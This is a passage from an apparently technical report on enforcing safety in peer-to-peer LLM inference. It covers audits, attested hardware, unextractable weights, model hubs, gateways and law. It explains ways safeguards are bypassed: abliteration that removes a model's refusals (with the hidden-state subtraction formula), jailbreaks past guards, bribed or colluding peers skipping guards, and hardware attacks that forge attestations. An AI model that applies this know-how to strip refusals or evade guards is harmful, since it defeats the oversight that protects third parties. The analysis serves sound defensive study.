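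Peers must not know in advance which jobs the network will audit. In Lin and Zhang's design, the peer delivers its work and a receipt goes into a public log. A random number published afterward determines which receipts to audit. Anyone can repeat the selection, so the gateway can't secretly exempt favored peers.

New peers have no unpaid earnings, so the network audits them more often at first. If it always audits the first job, a deposit of 11% of one payment is enough. A peer that completes 2,000 jobs a day would face about 21 audits before its earnings filled the seven-day window. A peer that gets caught and returns under a new name has to repeat this process.

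Audits can also punish honest peers by mistake. Let f be the chance that an audit wrongly flags an honest job. Each job then costs an honest peer p · f · E on average. If honest peers will tolerate losing at most 1% of their income this way,

p · f · E ≤ 0.01 · r.

Using the smallest p that deters cheating, r / (d · E), gives

f ≤ 0.01 · d = 0.9%.

A longer payment delay or a larger network doesn't relax this limit. With the safety factor of 2, peers face twice as many audits, so the limit falls to 0.45%.

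The formula works only if peers have something to lose. Petals offers no payment and requires no deposit, so B and E are both zero and no number of audits can satisfy the condition. The network could still remove peers that cheat, and volunteers gain little by cheating to save electricity. But someone who wants to change other people's answers may care more about doing so than about losing earnings.

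Audits also can't detect a peer that copies prompts, because it still returns the right answer. For that misconduct d is zero, so even auditing every job wouldn't help. Lin and Zhang therefore send outside peers only requests whose senders have agreed to let strangers read them.

### Putting a guard in the contract

A network could use the same system to enforce a filter, though Lin and Zhang don't propose this and the example here is hypothetical. The job contract would include digests of both the model and a guard, and set the score at which the guard must block an answer. The peer would run both and return the guard's score. An auditor would repeat both calculations, and skipping the guard would count as cheating even if the answer was harmless.

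Audits would work well against peers that skip the guard to save computing power. The guard is only part of the job, so a peer gains less than one payment by skipping it, and 0.32 audits a day are enough to deter this.

A malicious user could offer peers 20 times the normal payment to skip the guard. Then g is 20r instead of r, and the number of audits needed rises from 0.32 to about 6.3 per peer per day. The highest tolerable rate of false flags falls from 0.9% to 0.045%, or half that with the safety factor.

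It would also be much harder to show that the auditing method meets the stricter limit. To be 95% confident that a false-flag rate is below f, a tester needs about 3/f independent honest runs with no false flags. That is about 330 runs for 0.9% and 6,700 for 0.045%. Ong and colleagues' hardware tests used 400 prompts on each of three models, which is too few for the stricter limit.

Guards would add false flags. If the contract requires blocking scores above 0.5, one machine might calculate 0.499 and another 0.501 because of rounding. Lin and Zhang allow auditors to abstain when they can't resolve a difference, and a network could let them abstain on scores close to the limit. But users could then look for forbidden prompts that score just above the limit.

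Peers with little work would be especially easy to bribe. A peer that completes ten jobs a day at one cent each has 70 cents in unpaid earnings. Even if the network audited every job, the peer's expected loss from cheating would be 63 cents, so a bribe of 64 cents would be enough. For a peer that completes 2,000 jobs a day, the expected loss would be $126. To deter a $1,000 bribe, the deposit and unpaid earnings would have to total more than $1,100, which few people who lend out a spare graphics card would risk.

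### Correct computation and acceptable use

All these methods show at most that a peer ran the agreed computation, not that the request was acceptable. A proof that a model produced certain instructions is equally valid whether the instructions are for baking bread or making a weapon. A guard in the contract makes a safety decision part of the computation, but an audit confirms only that the guard ran. If a jailbreak causes the guard to give a wrong score, the auditor will get the same score and approve the job.

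A colluding user and peer can also avoid the contract, just as they can avoid a quota, by arranging the job and the payment privately. No receipt goes into the log, so there is nothing to audit, and the peer doesn't risk its unpaid earnings from other jobs. More frequent audits would therefore stop only bribes for jobs that go through the network. In layer-split serving, honest peers could refuse to run their layers for any job without a contract, so one of the machines handling the text would have to run the guard.

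Audits also reduce privacy, because repeating a job requires its prompt. The network may audit any job, so someone has to keep every prompt at least until the network selects which jobs to check. In Lin and Zhang's design, the service can keep the inputs it needs for audits under restricted access until the payment window closes. The public log contains only digests, which prevent anyone from swapping in a harmless prompt later. VeriLLM gives the complete text to its scheduler and to the checkers of the first segment, and checkers of later segments may be able to reconstruct it from hidden states. Adding checkers makes cheating easier to detect but gives more strangers a chance to read the prompt.

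Researchers are looking for ways to check work without exposing the prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds verification on methods that hide the prompt even from the machine that processes it, but those methods add significant overhead. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, describe a protocol that lets a client use Llama 2 70B with 179 megabytes of local storage instead of the 140 gigabytes it would need to run the model locally. Hardware attestation, which can verify a user's app, can also verify the code a peer runs without anyone repeating the work.

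Users can also audit peers themselves, since they already know their own prompts. A Petals client has every peer's inputs and outputs. With BLOOM compressed to 8 bits and split among 22 peers, the client could download one peer's share of the weights, about 8 gigabytes, and rerun those layers over the whole conversation in one pass. If one peer cheated every time, checking a random peer on each request would give the user about a 50% chance of finding it within 15 requests. This protects a user who wants the right answer, but a user colluding with the peer has no reason to run the check.

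## Attested hardware and models no peer can read

An audit requires a copy of the prompt and can't detect whether a peer secretly keeps one. A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses both problems by hiding the prompt from the owner of the machine that processes it. *OpenPcc* (2026) proposes a system built on TEEs and describes purely cryptographic ways of hiding prompts as still too slow for large language models.

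### How a machine proves what it is running

Early TEEs had little memory and ran only software written specially for them, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Newer server processors can protect an entire virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, and ordinary programs run inside it without changes. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and isolates it from everything else on the server, so even the cloud company can't read it. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.

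Attestation lets someone far away check what is inside. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from a Stanford laboratory, describes this for a chatbot on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics card. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of its software. This hash is the measurement, m.
2. The software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. Anyone can use the public key, k, to encrypt a message that only this machine can read.
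3. The client sends a random number, n. The processor signs m, k and n together, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The client checks the signature and compares m with the measurement of the published code.
5. If everything matches, the client encrypts the prompt and sends it.

| What the client checks | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The signature traces back to the chip maker | An ordinary computer that pretends to have a TEE |
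| m matches the published code | Altered software, such as a server that copies prompts |
| n is the number the client just sent | An old attestation from before someone changed the software |
| k is part of the signed statement | A machine in the middle that substitutes its own key |

The graphics card also has to attest, because it does most of the computation. The client can run all these checks on the user's own computer. Phala, which sells this kind of service, makes this its main selling point in *Private Inference*, since customers don't have to trust any of the company's claims.

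A matching measurement identifies the code, but someone still has to read the code to learn what it does. They must also be able to build exactly the program that produces m from the published source. Google, for example, publishes the start-up software for its protected virtual machines only in compiled form, without the source. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual points out in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that outsiders can recognize that program but can't easily check what it does.

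### Proving that nobody is watching, or that a guard is

A client can use the same attestation mechanism to insist on code that never stores prompts or on code that runs every prompt through a guard. A single program could do both, blocking dangerous requests without showing them to anyone.

Most companies that sell attested inference market it as a way to protect privacy. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that Phala uses attestation as evidence that it keeps no prompts. NEAR AI also runs open-weight models in TEEs, and the reseller Venice passes its users' encrypted prompts to such providers.

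Larger companies are adopting the technology too. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta all have versions in use. Meta's version lets WhatsApp summarize people's messages without Meta being able to read them. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* gives the company's aim as keeping users' private data private, "even from OpenAI".

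Anthropic is also interested in using TEEs to protect its models. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which it wrote with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, sets out design principles and risks for systems that do this. Pattern Labs connects the paper with a RAND report that defines five levels of security for model weights. For the top two, meant to withstand attackers such as foreign governments, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, the general name for TEE technology.

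Fewer companies have used attestation for guards. Tetali argues that attestation can support strong safeguards without staff routinely reading conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes Private Safety Processing, which has a similar goal.

Attested privacy can also come with weaker safeguards. NEAR AI advertises "private, uncensored models" for finding software vulnerabilities and has opened them to every account, though it says it enforces limits in other ways. An attestation from such a service could prove that a model with its refusals removed is running where nobody can monitor it.

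### Two failures in November 2026

Phala and NEAR AI both reported break-ins in November 2026. The Phala breach came to light after the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode meant for testing. The attackers also got in through a monitoring dashboard that the TEE didn't protect. An outside developer had already reported similar problems at Phala.

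The assumption that the TEE was in use was false. A client that required a valid attestation before sending anything should have rejected that server. But most of Phala's traffic came through another company, OpenRouter, so many users relied on someone else to check the attestation.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, open-source software that the company used to run its models, to run code inside a protected machine. On November 8 the attacker could have read the requests on that machine, including confidential ones. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. The TEE was working, and the machine was running the published code. The failed assumption here was that the attested code had no serious flaws.

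A flaw like this threatens guards as well as privacy. The processor takes the measurement when the software starts, so code an intruder adds later doesn't normally change m. The machine could keep producing valid attestations after the intruder switched off its guard.

Publishing the code helps only if people find the flaws in time. The company teemoon had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. It noted part of the weakness but missed the two steps that made the attack possible. A researcher also found that Venice's server could replace the key used to encrypt answers, so an insider could have read them. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this.

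Professional audits can find more. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in WhatsApp's system, including eight serious ones that might have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. Miller found only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice. A volunteer network would have even less money for audits.

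### Which machines can attest

Nvidia offers confidential computing on its H100, H200, B100 and B200 server cards, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. The 8-gigabyte gaming cards that Petals accepts are not on that list. The computer's processor must also support confidential computing, and Intel's version, TDX, requires a recent Xeon server chip. So a typical volunteer's home computer can't prove to strangers what it is running.

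*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* proposes a confidential tier for BeeNet only once TEEs and attestation have matured. Until then, sensitive requests stay on devices the requester trusts or on the operator's own machines.

Server cards also reduce the need to split a model among strangers. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so three can hold BLOOM at 8-bit precision, compared with 22 of the smallest cards. A network that accepted only attested machines would consist mostly of data center servers and leave out the idle home computers that Petals was designed to use.

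### Releasing the weights only to a guarded machine

An attested peer is better for an honest user than an audited one because it protects the prompt and no one has to repeat the computation. If the model's weights are open, though, a malicious user can avoid attested peers by running the same model on a peer that doesn't attest or on a rented machine with no guard.

Secret weights would take away that choice. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes how a company could send out encrypted weights that only an attested machine can use. Red Hat is working on this technology with Tinfoil, an open-source community. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that to steal the weights, someone would have to break the same protections that guard users' prompts.

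A developer could tie the weights to a guard in the same way. The following design for a peer-to-peer network is hypothetical. The developer packs the model server and the guard into one virtual machine, publishes its measurement and encrypts the weights. Anyone can download the encrypted file, but it is useless without the key. A peer starts the virtual machine and sends an attestation to a key holder, who releases the key only if the signature is valid, the random number is fresh, and

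m = H(model server, guard, settings)

is on a list of approved measurements. H is the hash function, and the settings include the score at which the guard blocks an answer.

The key holder encrypts the key so that only the protected machine can read it. The software inside then unlocks the weights and passes every prompt and answer through the guard. If the peer's owner deletes the guard or raises the blocking score, m changes and the key never arrives.

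Unlike a quota or an audit, this safeguard could withstand collusion between the user and the owner. Even if both want the guard gone, and whatever bribe the user offers, they can't run the job privately because no usable copy of the model exists outside the protected machines.

The design would also restore the power to withdraw a model. The software could discard its key every day and ask for a new one. If someone found a serious flaw in the guard, the key holder could take that version off the list, and machines still running it would stop working within a day.

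Researchers would lose much of what Petals gives them. The client couldn't inspect hidden states or choose its own sampling method, because the guard has to check the text before it leaves the protected machine. Peers would also have to refuse custom adapters and soft prompts, or the guard would have to work on models whose behavior users had changed. The guard would still make mistakes. A jailbreak that gets past it works just as well inside a TEE, and nobody can read the transcript afterward to find out what happened.

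### How hard the hardware is to break

This safeguard is only as secure as the chip, and in a peer-to-peer network the person who has the chip may be the attacker. In September and October 2025, researchers published two attacks that extract the attestation keys from Intel's system. Someone with a stolen key can make any computer look like a genuine TEE. Either attack requires about $1,000 in equipment and access to the server, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

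In the first attack, WireTap, researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of a blockchain called Secret Network, which then sent them its master secret. A key holder that relied on attestation alone could hand over a model's weights in the same way. The researchers advised networks like Secret Network not to let just anyone join as a trusted machine.

After the WireTap attack, Phala told its operators to retire the older Intel technology it affected, and moved to TDX and Nvidia's system. The second attack, TEE.fail, works against TDX too. It also bypasses the protection on Nvidia's cards, because their attestations aren't tied to a particular virtual machine and an attacker can use a valid one from another card.

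Intel and AMD don't plan to fix this. They say their products aren't meant to stop attacks by someone who can physically tamper with a server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that this is exactly the threat the products are supposed to address. A software update can't repair the weakness, so it lasts as long as the hardware does. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported another attack, in which someone who controls the server replays old encrypted data from its memory.

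A large cloud company can say that guards and cameras keep attackers away from its servers, but the attestation itself may not show where a server is. Google's start-up software also runs outside Google's buildings, and with TDX, a server in a basement would produce an attestation that looks the same as one from a Google data center. Intel has designed an endorsement that would let a hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. A volunteer could sign one too, but it would be backed only by the volunteer's own word.

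Adding peers makes secrets harder to keep. When several peers check the same calculation, one honest peer is enough to expose an error. When several peers hold the same secret, one dishonest peer is enough to leak it. Suppose each of 110 peers holds the whole model in a TEE, and each owner has a 1% chance of being both willing and able to break it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^110 ≈ 67%.

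Once the model's weights leak, it is like any other open-weight model, and the key holder can no longer withdraw it. This ends the safeguard for everyone, so the damage is wider than from a leaked prompt, which harms the people it concerns.

### Who has to be trusted

If volunteers can't be trusted with the hardware, the network could release keys only to machines in data centers with good physical security. Everyone would still depend on several other parties.

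The chip maker could sign a false attestation or lose its signing keys. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep master keys that a government could demand, but admits this is speculation. The code's developers could leave a flaw in it, as happened with SGLang, or hide a deliberate one. Outside reviewers reduce this risk if they can read all the code, including the guard, though publishing the guard makes it easier to attack.

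The key holder has the most direct power, because it decides which measurements to approve. It could approve an unguarded version for a favored customer. A public log of every approval would let others notice, provided the software refused keys that weren't in the log. The developer could also split the key so that, for example, five of nine organizations had to agree to use it. That would make secret exceptions harder but also slow urgent repairs.

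Third parties who might be harmed by the model's output have to trust all of them, plus the companies that house the machines. An honest user who only wants privacy is in a similar position but, unlike those third parties, can choose a different service.

### A model that exists only in pieces

A network of peers might be able to keep weights secret without special hardware, because in layer-split serving each peer holds only part of the model. But a patient attacker could leave and rejoin under new names, collecting different layers each time until they had the whole model.

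*Unextractable Protocol Models*, by Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research (2026), describes a way to stop participants from taking a model's weights. Pluralis wants strangers to train large models together and share the income, but nobody would need to pay for a model if any participant could do this. The method keeps changing the weights so that pieces collected at different times don't fit together.

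As a simplified example, suppose one peer ends its part of the calculation by multiplying by 3, and the next peer begins by multiplying by 5. Together they multiply by 15. The first peer picks a random number, 2, and tells the second. The first then multiplies its 3 by 2 to get 6, and the second divides its 5 by 2 to get 2.5. The product is still 15. Half a minute later they repeat this with a new random number, 5, which changes the 6 to 30 and the 2.5 to 0.5. An attacker who copied the 6 before this change and the 0.5 after it gets 6 × 0.5 = 3 instead of 15.

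A real model uses large tables of numbers. If V is the last table in one peer's part and U is the first table in the next, the peers pick a random table M that has an inverse, and change

V → V · M and U → M⁻¹ · U.

The model's answers stay the same because M and its inverse cancel out: V · M · M⁻¹ · U = V · U. The peers then delete M. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, M is a table with 2,048 rows and columns, or about 4.2 million numbers, far too many to guess. To repair a mismatch, an attacker needs the product of all the tables the peers used between the two visits.

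In this design the network assigns peers to stages at random. Long and colleagues estimate an attacker's chance of collecting a full set of layers as

without changing the weights: (p · R · t)^S

with changing weights: (t − 2) · (3 · p · R)^S

where p is the attacker's share of the machines, R is the number of peers per stage, S is the number of stages, and t is the number of time steps. Take an attacker with 1% of the machines in a network with 22 stages and five peers per stage. If the weights stay the same, the first estimate reaches certainty after 20 steps. If the weights change every 30 seconds, the attacker's chance stays below one in a trillion over a whole year, because they would have to reach every stage within about three steps.

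The estimates hold only while the attacker's share is small. A group of peers that together cover every stage at the same moment can simply combine their layers, which still match. If the group runs 30% of the peers, its chance of covering 22 stages by luck is

(1 − 0.7^R)^22,

or 1.7% with five peers per stage and 53% with ten. Members could also leave and rejoin to try again. As with filters and quotas, adding peers weakens the safeguard. The method suits a model so large that no group comes close to running it alone, which is what Long and colleagues assume.

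### What the tests showed

Long and colleagues changed the weights of two small models, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 times. At low precision, rounding errors built up and eventually made the models useless. To fix this, they kept a high-precision copy on disk, applied each change to it, and loaded a rounded version onto the graphics card. The models then predicted text as well as before. Changing the larger model every 30 seconds added about 3% to its running time and 10% to the memory it needed.

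They also simulated an attack by assembling a copy of Llama 3.2 1B from layers captured at different times. The copy predicted text no better than an untrained model. They then trained it further until it reached a perplexity of 20, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. This took at least 60% of the computation needed to bring an untrained model to the same level.

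If that figure held for a model that cost $100 million to train, stealing it would cost about $60 million. Teaching a filtered model the biology that its developers had left out cost about $200 in computing. But a model can reach a perplexity of 20 long before the end of a full training run, so the test doesn't show what it would cost to recover everything a finished model can do. The test also put a mismatch between every pair of neighboring layers, while a peer in a real network would hold several layers that fit together, and fewer mismatches might be cheaper to repair.

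An attacker who sees the hidden states for the same input at two different times may also be able to calculate the missing table directly. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent, but the attack still needs testing in a public network, where anyone can send the same prompt twice. So far they have only simulated the system on a single machine.

### Could the peers refuse together?

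If the method works, nobody can download the model, which undermines the argument that peer networks add little risk. If every peer serving a stage refuses a request, the user can't run the missing layers at home. Refusals by peers would therefore restrict users more than they do in Petals.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the network could inspect the weights or switch the model off, which could help people run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together and enforce rules on its use, but they don't say how peers would do this.

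Peers could use probes. The hidden states change form each time the weights do, but a peer can adjust a linear probe in the same way as its layers. If the probe's weights are w and a hidden state h becomes h · M, then

(h · M) · (M⁻¹ · w) = h · w,

so the score stays the same. A nosy peer could use the same trick to keep reading prompts. Training the first probe would be harder than for an open-weight model, because outside researchers couldn't study the model on their own computers. The developers would probably have to train it along with the model.

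The peers could then vote. Every new token passes through all the stages, so peers could compare warnings before starting on the next token. Suppose a probe at each of 22 stages catches half of all forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and the probes' mistakes are unrelated. Blocking a request after a single warning would stop 20% of harmless requests. Requiring three warnings would reduce that to 0.13% and still stop more than 99.9% of forbidden requests. Real probes would do worse, since they would tend to miss the same requests.

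A vote binds only the peers that follow it, so a user who can choose the peers may be able to avoid it, as with filters. Three malicious peers could also forge warnings to block anyone they liked.

The peers at any one stage could also shut the model down by all deleting their layers, and nobody could restore it without a backup. This would let a small group withdraw a dangerous model, but also destroy a useful one or hold it for ransom. Ordinarily, participants would have a financial reason to keep the model running, since they would earn money each time someone used it.

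## Central points that remain

Most networks that people call decentralized still rely on a few central parties, such as the website that stores the weights or the server that assigns requests. These parties can usually withdraw a model or turn away a user on their own, without a vote among peers.

Petals still relies on several central points. Volunteers download the model's layers from Hugging Face, and users publish their adapters there. A new machine finds the network's directory through an introducing peer, a machine with a known address that connects newcomers to the others. Nearly everyone runs the developers' software unmodified.

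| Party | Which of an operator's powers it has | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Withdrawing a model or add-on | Keep a copy or find another site |
| Gateway | Reading prompts in most designs, remembering users, refusing users and serving peers | Use another gateway or contact a peer directly |
| Reseller | The same, over its own customers | Buy from someone else |
| Introducing peer | Refusing newcomers | Get any other member's address |
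| Payment service | Tying an account to a person, refusing payments | Use a free network or pay another way |
| Maintainers of the default software | Deciding which code runs, for people who install updates | Keep the old version or edit the code |

### Model hubs

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "heretic" or uncensored, which means someone has removed their refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, contrasts this number with the site's content policy, which bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these, so the number is not a count of violations. The developer of Heretic, a tool that removes refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

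Abliteration builds on a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses. In simplified form, someone averages the model's hidden states for harmful prompts, subtracts the average for harmless ones, and scales the difference to length 1. The result, r, is the direction that separates the two. Removing it from each hidden state h,

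h ← h − (h · r) r,

makes the model much less likely to refuse. People usually build this change into the weights and upload the result. A hub can decline to host the altered model, but it can't stop anyone from making one at home. In the basic version of Petals, hidden states return to the client between peers, so a client might be able to do the subtraction there and leave the peers' weights alone. It would act only at the hand-overs instead of after every layer, which may be too seldom to work.

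In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, and other uploaders still advertised models for attacks. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed the first model and not the others. If Hugging Face decides based on how a model is advertised, uploaders can keep their models online by rewording the description.

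A hub can also protect its users. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the security firm Malspark found five malicious models on Hugging Face. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three were meant to make AI agents download and run a script. At least four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, so the attackers were apparently targeting people who wanted models without refusals. Hugging Face disabled all five, but on November 29 one of the files was still available from Ollama, another source of models, where the page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file by its digest, so an attacker could have avoided this check by changing one byte.

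Withdrawing a model doesn't recall existing copies, but it can make the model much less accessible, as Casper and colleagues note. For a swarm, that could matter. Suppose a hub withdraws a model that a network serves in 22 stages with five peers each, and half of the remaining peers leave each month. If newcomers can't get the weights elsewhere, the chance that every stage still has a peer after m months is

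(1 − (1 − 0.5^m)^5)^22.

That is about 50% after one month and 0.3% after two. But a single public copy on another site would let newcomers join again. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, for example, offers open models through file-sharing links and advertises that nobody can take them down.

### Gateways and resellers

A gateway has more of an operator's powers than a hub does, because every request passes through it. OpenRouter is a gateway that sends customers' requests to other companies that run the models. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) puts its catalog at more than 600 models and more than 80 providers. Those providers are businesses, not volunteers, but they have the same role as peers that hold the whole model.

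From July to November 2026, HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Each contained unique web links and working login keys, some for empty accounts on Amazon's cloud, so anyone who used one must have obtained the prompt. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys within hours. Resellers and a Chinese AI laboratory also used planted secrets. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, adds that some services ignored customers' instructions not to retain data.

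On November 22 OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and stopped listing 125 endpoints as keeping no data. An endpoint is a provider's entry point for one model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some of the 125 changes were precautions. The company is also checking whether providers secretly forward requests to others. By December 1 it hadn't named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, whose breach involved a server left in a testing mode. OpenRouter had sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, which was most of Phala's traffic, and sent none after November 11. Those tokens were at most 0.3% of the about 25 trillion that OpenRouter handles each day.

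A gateway can therefore punish a serving peer severely while losing little itself. It has less power over users, who can go to another gateway or directly to a provider, including one the gateway has removed.

Planted secrets would also work in a peer-to-peer network, and no operator has to send them. They can expose a peer that copies prompts, which repeating its computation can't do. In a split model, a stolen secret points to a whole chain rather than one peer, but comparing chains narrows the search. Suppose there are 22 stages with five peers each, clients pick peers at random, and a single thief tries every secret it sees. After five stolen secrets, the thief is the only peer common to all five chains with probability

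(1 − (1/5)^4)^21 ≈ 97%.

A peer that reads prompts without using what it finds would still go undetected. If a peer were caught using stolen data, each client would also have to remove it from its own list, because Petals has no one who can remove a peer for everyone, as OpenRouter could.

Resellers make it harder to know whom to refuse. A provider that gets its requests from a reseller may see thousands of customers as one, so it can't ban an individual customer without the reseller's help. It can threaten to cut off the reseller, which gives the reseller a reason to watch its customers. The user may not know which company reads the prompt. Rašić advises OpenRouter's customers to choose specific providers they can vouch for instead of leaving the choice to the router.

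### A gateway that plans to give up its powers

Lin and Zhang's Open Inference Market, the network design behind BeeNet, deliberately begins with one operator. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* argues that a useful service first needs someone accountable for delivery. The operator then hands over four powers and must publish evidence at each stage. The paper doesn't discuss misuse by users, so the last column below is an inference from the design.

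| Stage | Power handed over | What happens to safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. External supply | Owning the computers | The gateway can still filter, count and ban, but owners can copy prompts or take private jobs |
| 2. Checkable accounts | Writing the records | The gateway keeps those powers but can't secretly rewrite what happened |
| 3. Independent audit | Judging the work | Outside auditors decide whether a peer ran the agreed model, and the agreed guard if there is one |
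| 4. Portable settlement | Releasing payments | Several operators accept the same peers' receipts, so a user banned by one can try another |

BeeNet is at the first stage. Filters, monitoring, quotas and bans would still work at the second and third stages, and the third could make a guard on the peers more reliable, since the operator could no longer excuse a favored peer. At the fourth stage, no single operator would enforce these safeguards. Deciding which users and requests to accept isn't among the four powers, so each operator would presumably still do this for its own gateway. If each operator independently has a 90% chance of enforcing a ban, the chance that all of them enforce it is 59% with five operators and 12% with 20.

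The operators could prevent this by adding safety rules to their shared terms. They could then refuse to honor receipts from a gateway that doesn't filter, so peers would not be paid for the work they did for it. This would keep the safeguards in force without a single operator, but whoever wrote the shared terms would have much of the power a single operator would have.

### Committees and introducing peers

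PlanetServe has no gateway, but it does have a committee of verification nodes, which are servers run by organizations or people with credentials, such as a well-known university research team. In Fang and colleagues' design, new users register an internet address and a public key with the committee, then download lists of other users and of serving peers, signed by more than two thirds of the committee. The committee also sends peers anonymous test prompts and scores their answers. An organization whose score falls too low can't deploy its own model on the network.

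In a committee of ten, a list needs seven signatures. Seven members could therefore drop a peer from the next list, and four could block every new list by refusing to sign. The design assumes attackers control at most three members.

The committee could easily enforce a rule about which models peers serve, but a rule about what users ask would be much harder. A prompt travels in encrypted pieces through other users' machines, so the peer that receives it can read it but doesn't know who wrote it. The committee knows who has registered but doesn't see their prompts. Fang and colleagues let whoever deploys a model set the policy on who may use it. Enforcing such a policy without giving up anonymity would require something like the anonymous tokens that limit requests.

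Introducing peers have even less power. In Petals, they can refuse a newcomer, but they can't read prompts or control machines already in the network. The newcomer can still join with one working address, which any member can post on a forum. Introducing peers could help by refusing outdated software with a known flaw, since most people who run it don't want to get around the rule. In a Buzz community, the relay that introduces members also keeps the membership list, so its refusal has more effect.

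### Payments and default software

A network that pays its peers usually needs some way to turn users' money into earnings, and an outside payment company can then set conditions. Petals has no payments to block. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, lost its card processor in May 2025 over sexual content made with AI, but it stayed online. A payment company can put pressure on a whole service, but it doesn't see individual prompts, so it tends to act against broad categories that include legal material.

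The maintainers of the default software reach nearly every peer that installs updates. Block, for example, could release the next version of MeshLLM without the command that joins the public mesh. People could keep the old version or restore the command, since the code is open, but many wouldn't bother. Maintainers lose this reach when they stop releasing updates. Petals' last release was in 2023, so a safety rule added to its code today would reach only people who look for it.

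### What the law asks of a peer

These parties also have a legal reason to act. European and American rules treat people who store or pass on other people's material more leniently than those who produce it. A peer that computes a few layers of a model does not fit either description neatly, and courts do not appear to have settled which one applies.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects a "mere conduit" from liability for what it transmits, provided it doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the content. A PlanetServe user who forwards encrypted pieces seems to qualify. A serving peer probably doesn't, because its function is to change the numbers it receives. The peer wouldn't automatically be liable, but its liability would depend on each country's ordinary law, under which the peer's knowledge often matters.

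The act covers services "normally provided for remuneration", so an unpaid volunteer may fall outside it. But payment can be indirect. In *McFadden* (2016), decided under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a shop owner's free Wi-Fi counted because he used it to advertise his business. The court held that he didn't have to pay damages for a stranger's copyright infringement, but that a judge could order him to add a password and require users to identify themselves. A similar order against a peer would require password protection and user identification, which open networks don't have.

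A hub counts as a hosting service under the act. It is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it knows. It must also accept reports, give uploaders reasons for removals, and apply its own rules diligently and objectively, so uneven enforcement like Hugging Face's could be a legal problem. A host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must tell the authorities. The act imposes no general duty to monitor users.

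The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on those who develop AI or offer it under their own name, and on those who use it professionally. A volunteer who serves a few layers is hard to place in either group, while a gateway that sells a chatbot under its own brand fits more easily. People who remove a model's refusals usually won't have the duties of a general-purpose model developer. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested treating someone who modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if the change used more than a third of the original training computation.

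In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many lawsuits over information that someone else provided. It also protects services, including hubs and gateways, when they block objectionable material in good faith. It doesn't protect them from federal criminal prosecution or cover content they helped create. Lawyers disagree about whether a model's answer counts as the service's own creation, and the same doubt applies to a peer that helps compute the answer. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that offering a service to everyone, while knowing that some terrorists use it, wasn't enough to make a company liable for aiding an attack. Under that reasoning, a volunteer who runs the default software has a stronger defense than one who advertises help in avoiding bans.

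The duty to report child sexual abuse material is the clearest US rule that might apply to a peer. It covers providers of communication services and of "remote computing", which federal law defines as offering computer storage or processing to the public. Read literally, that definition includes a peer in a public swarm, even one that holds only three of the model's layers and charges nothing. It probably excludes a private mesh among colleagues.

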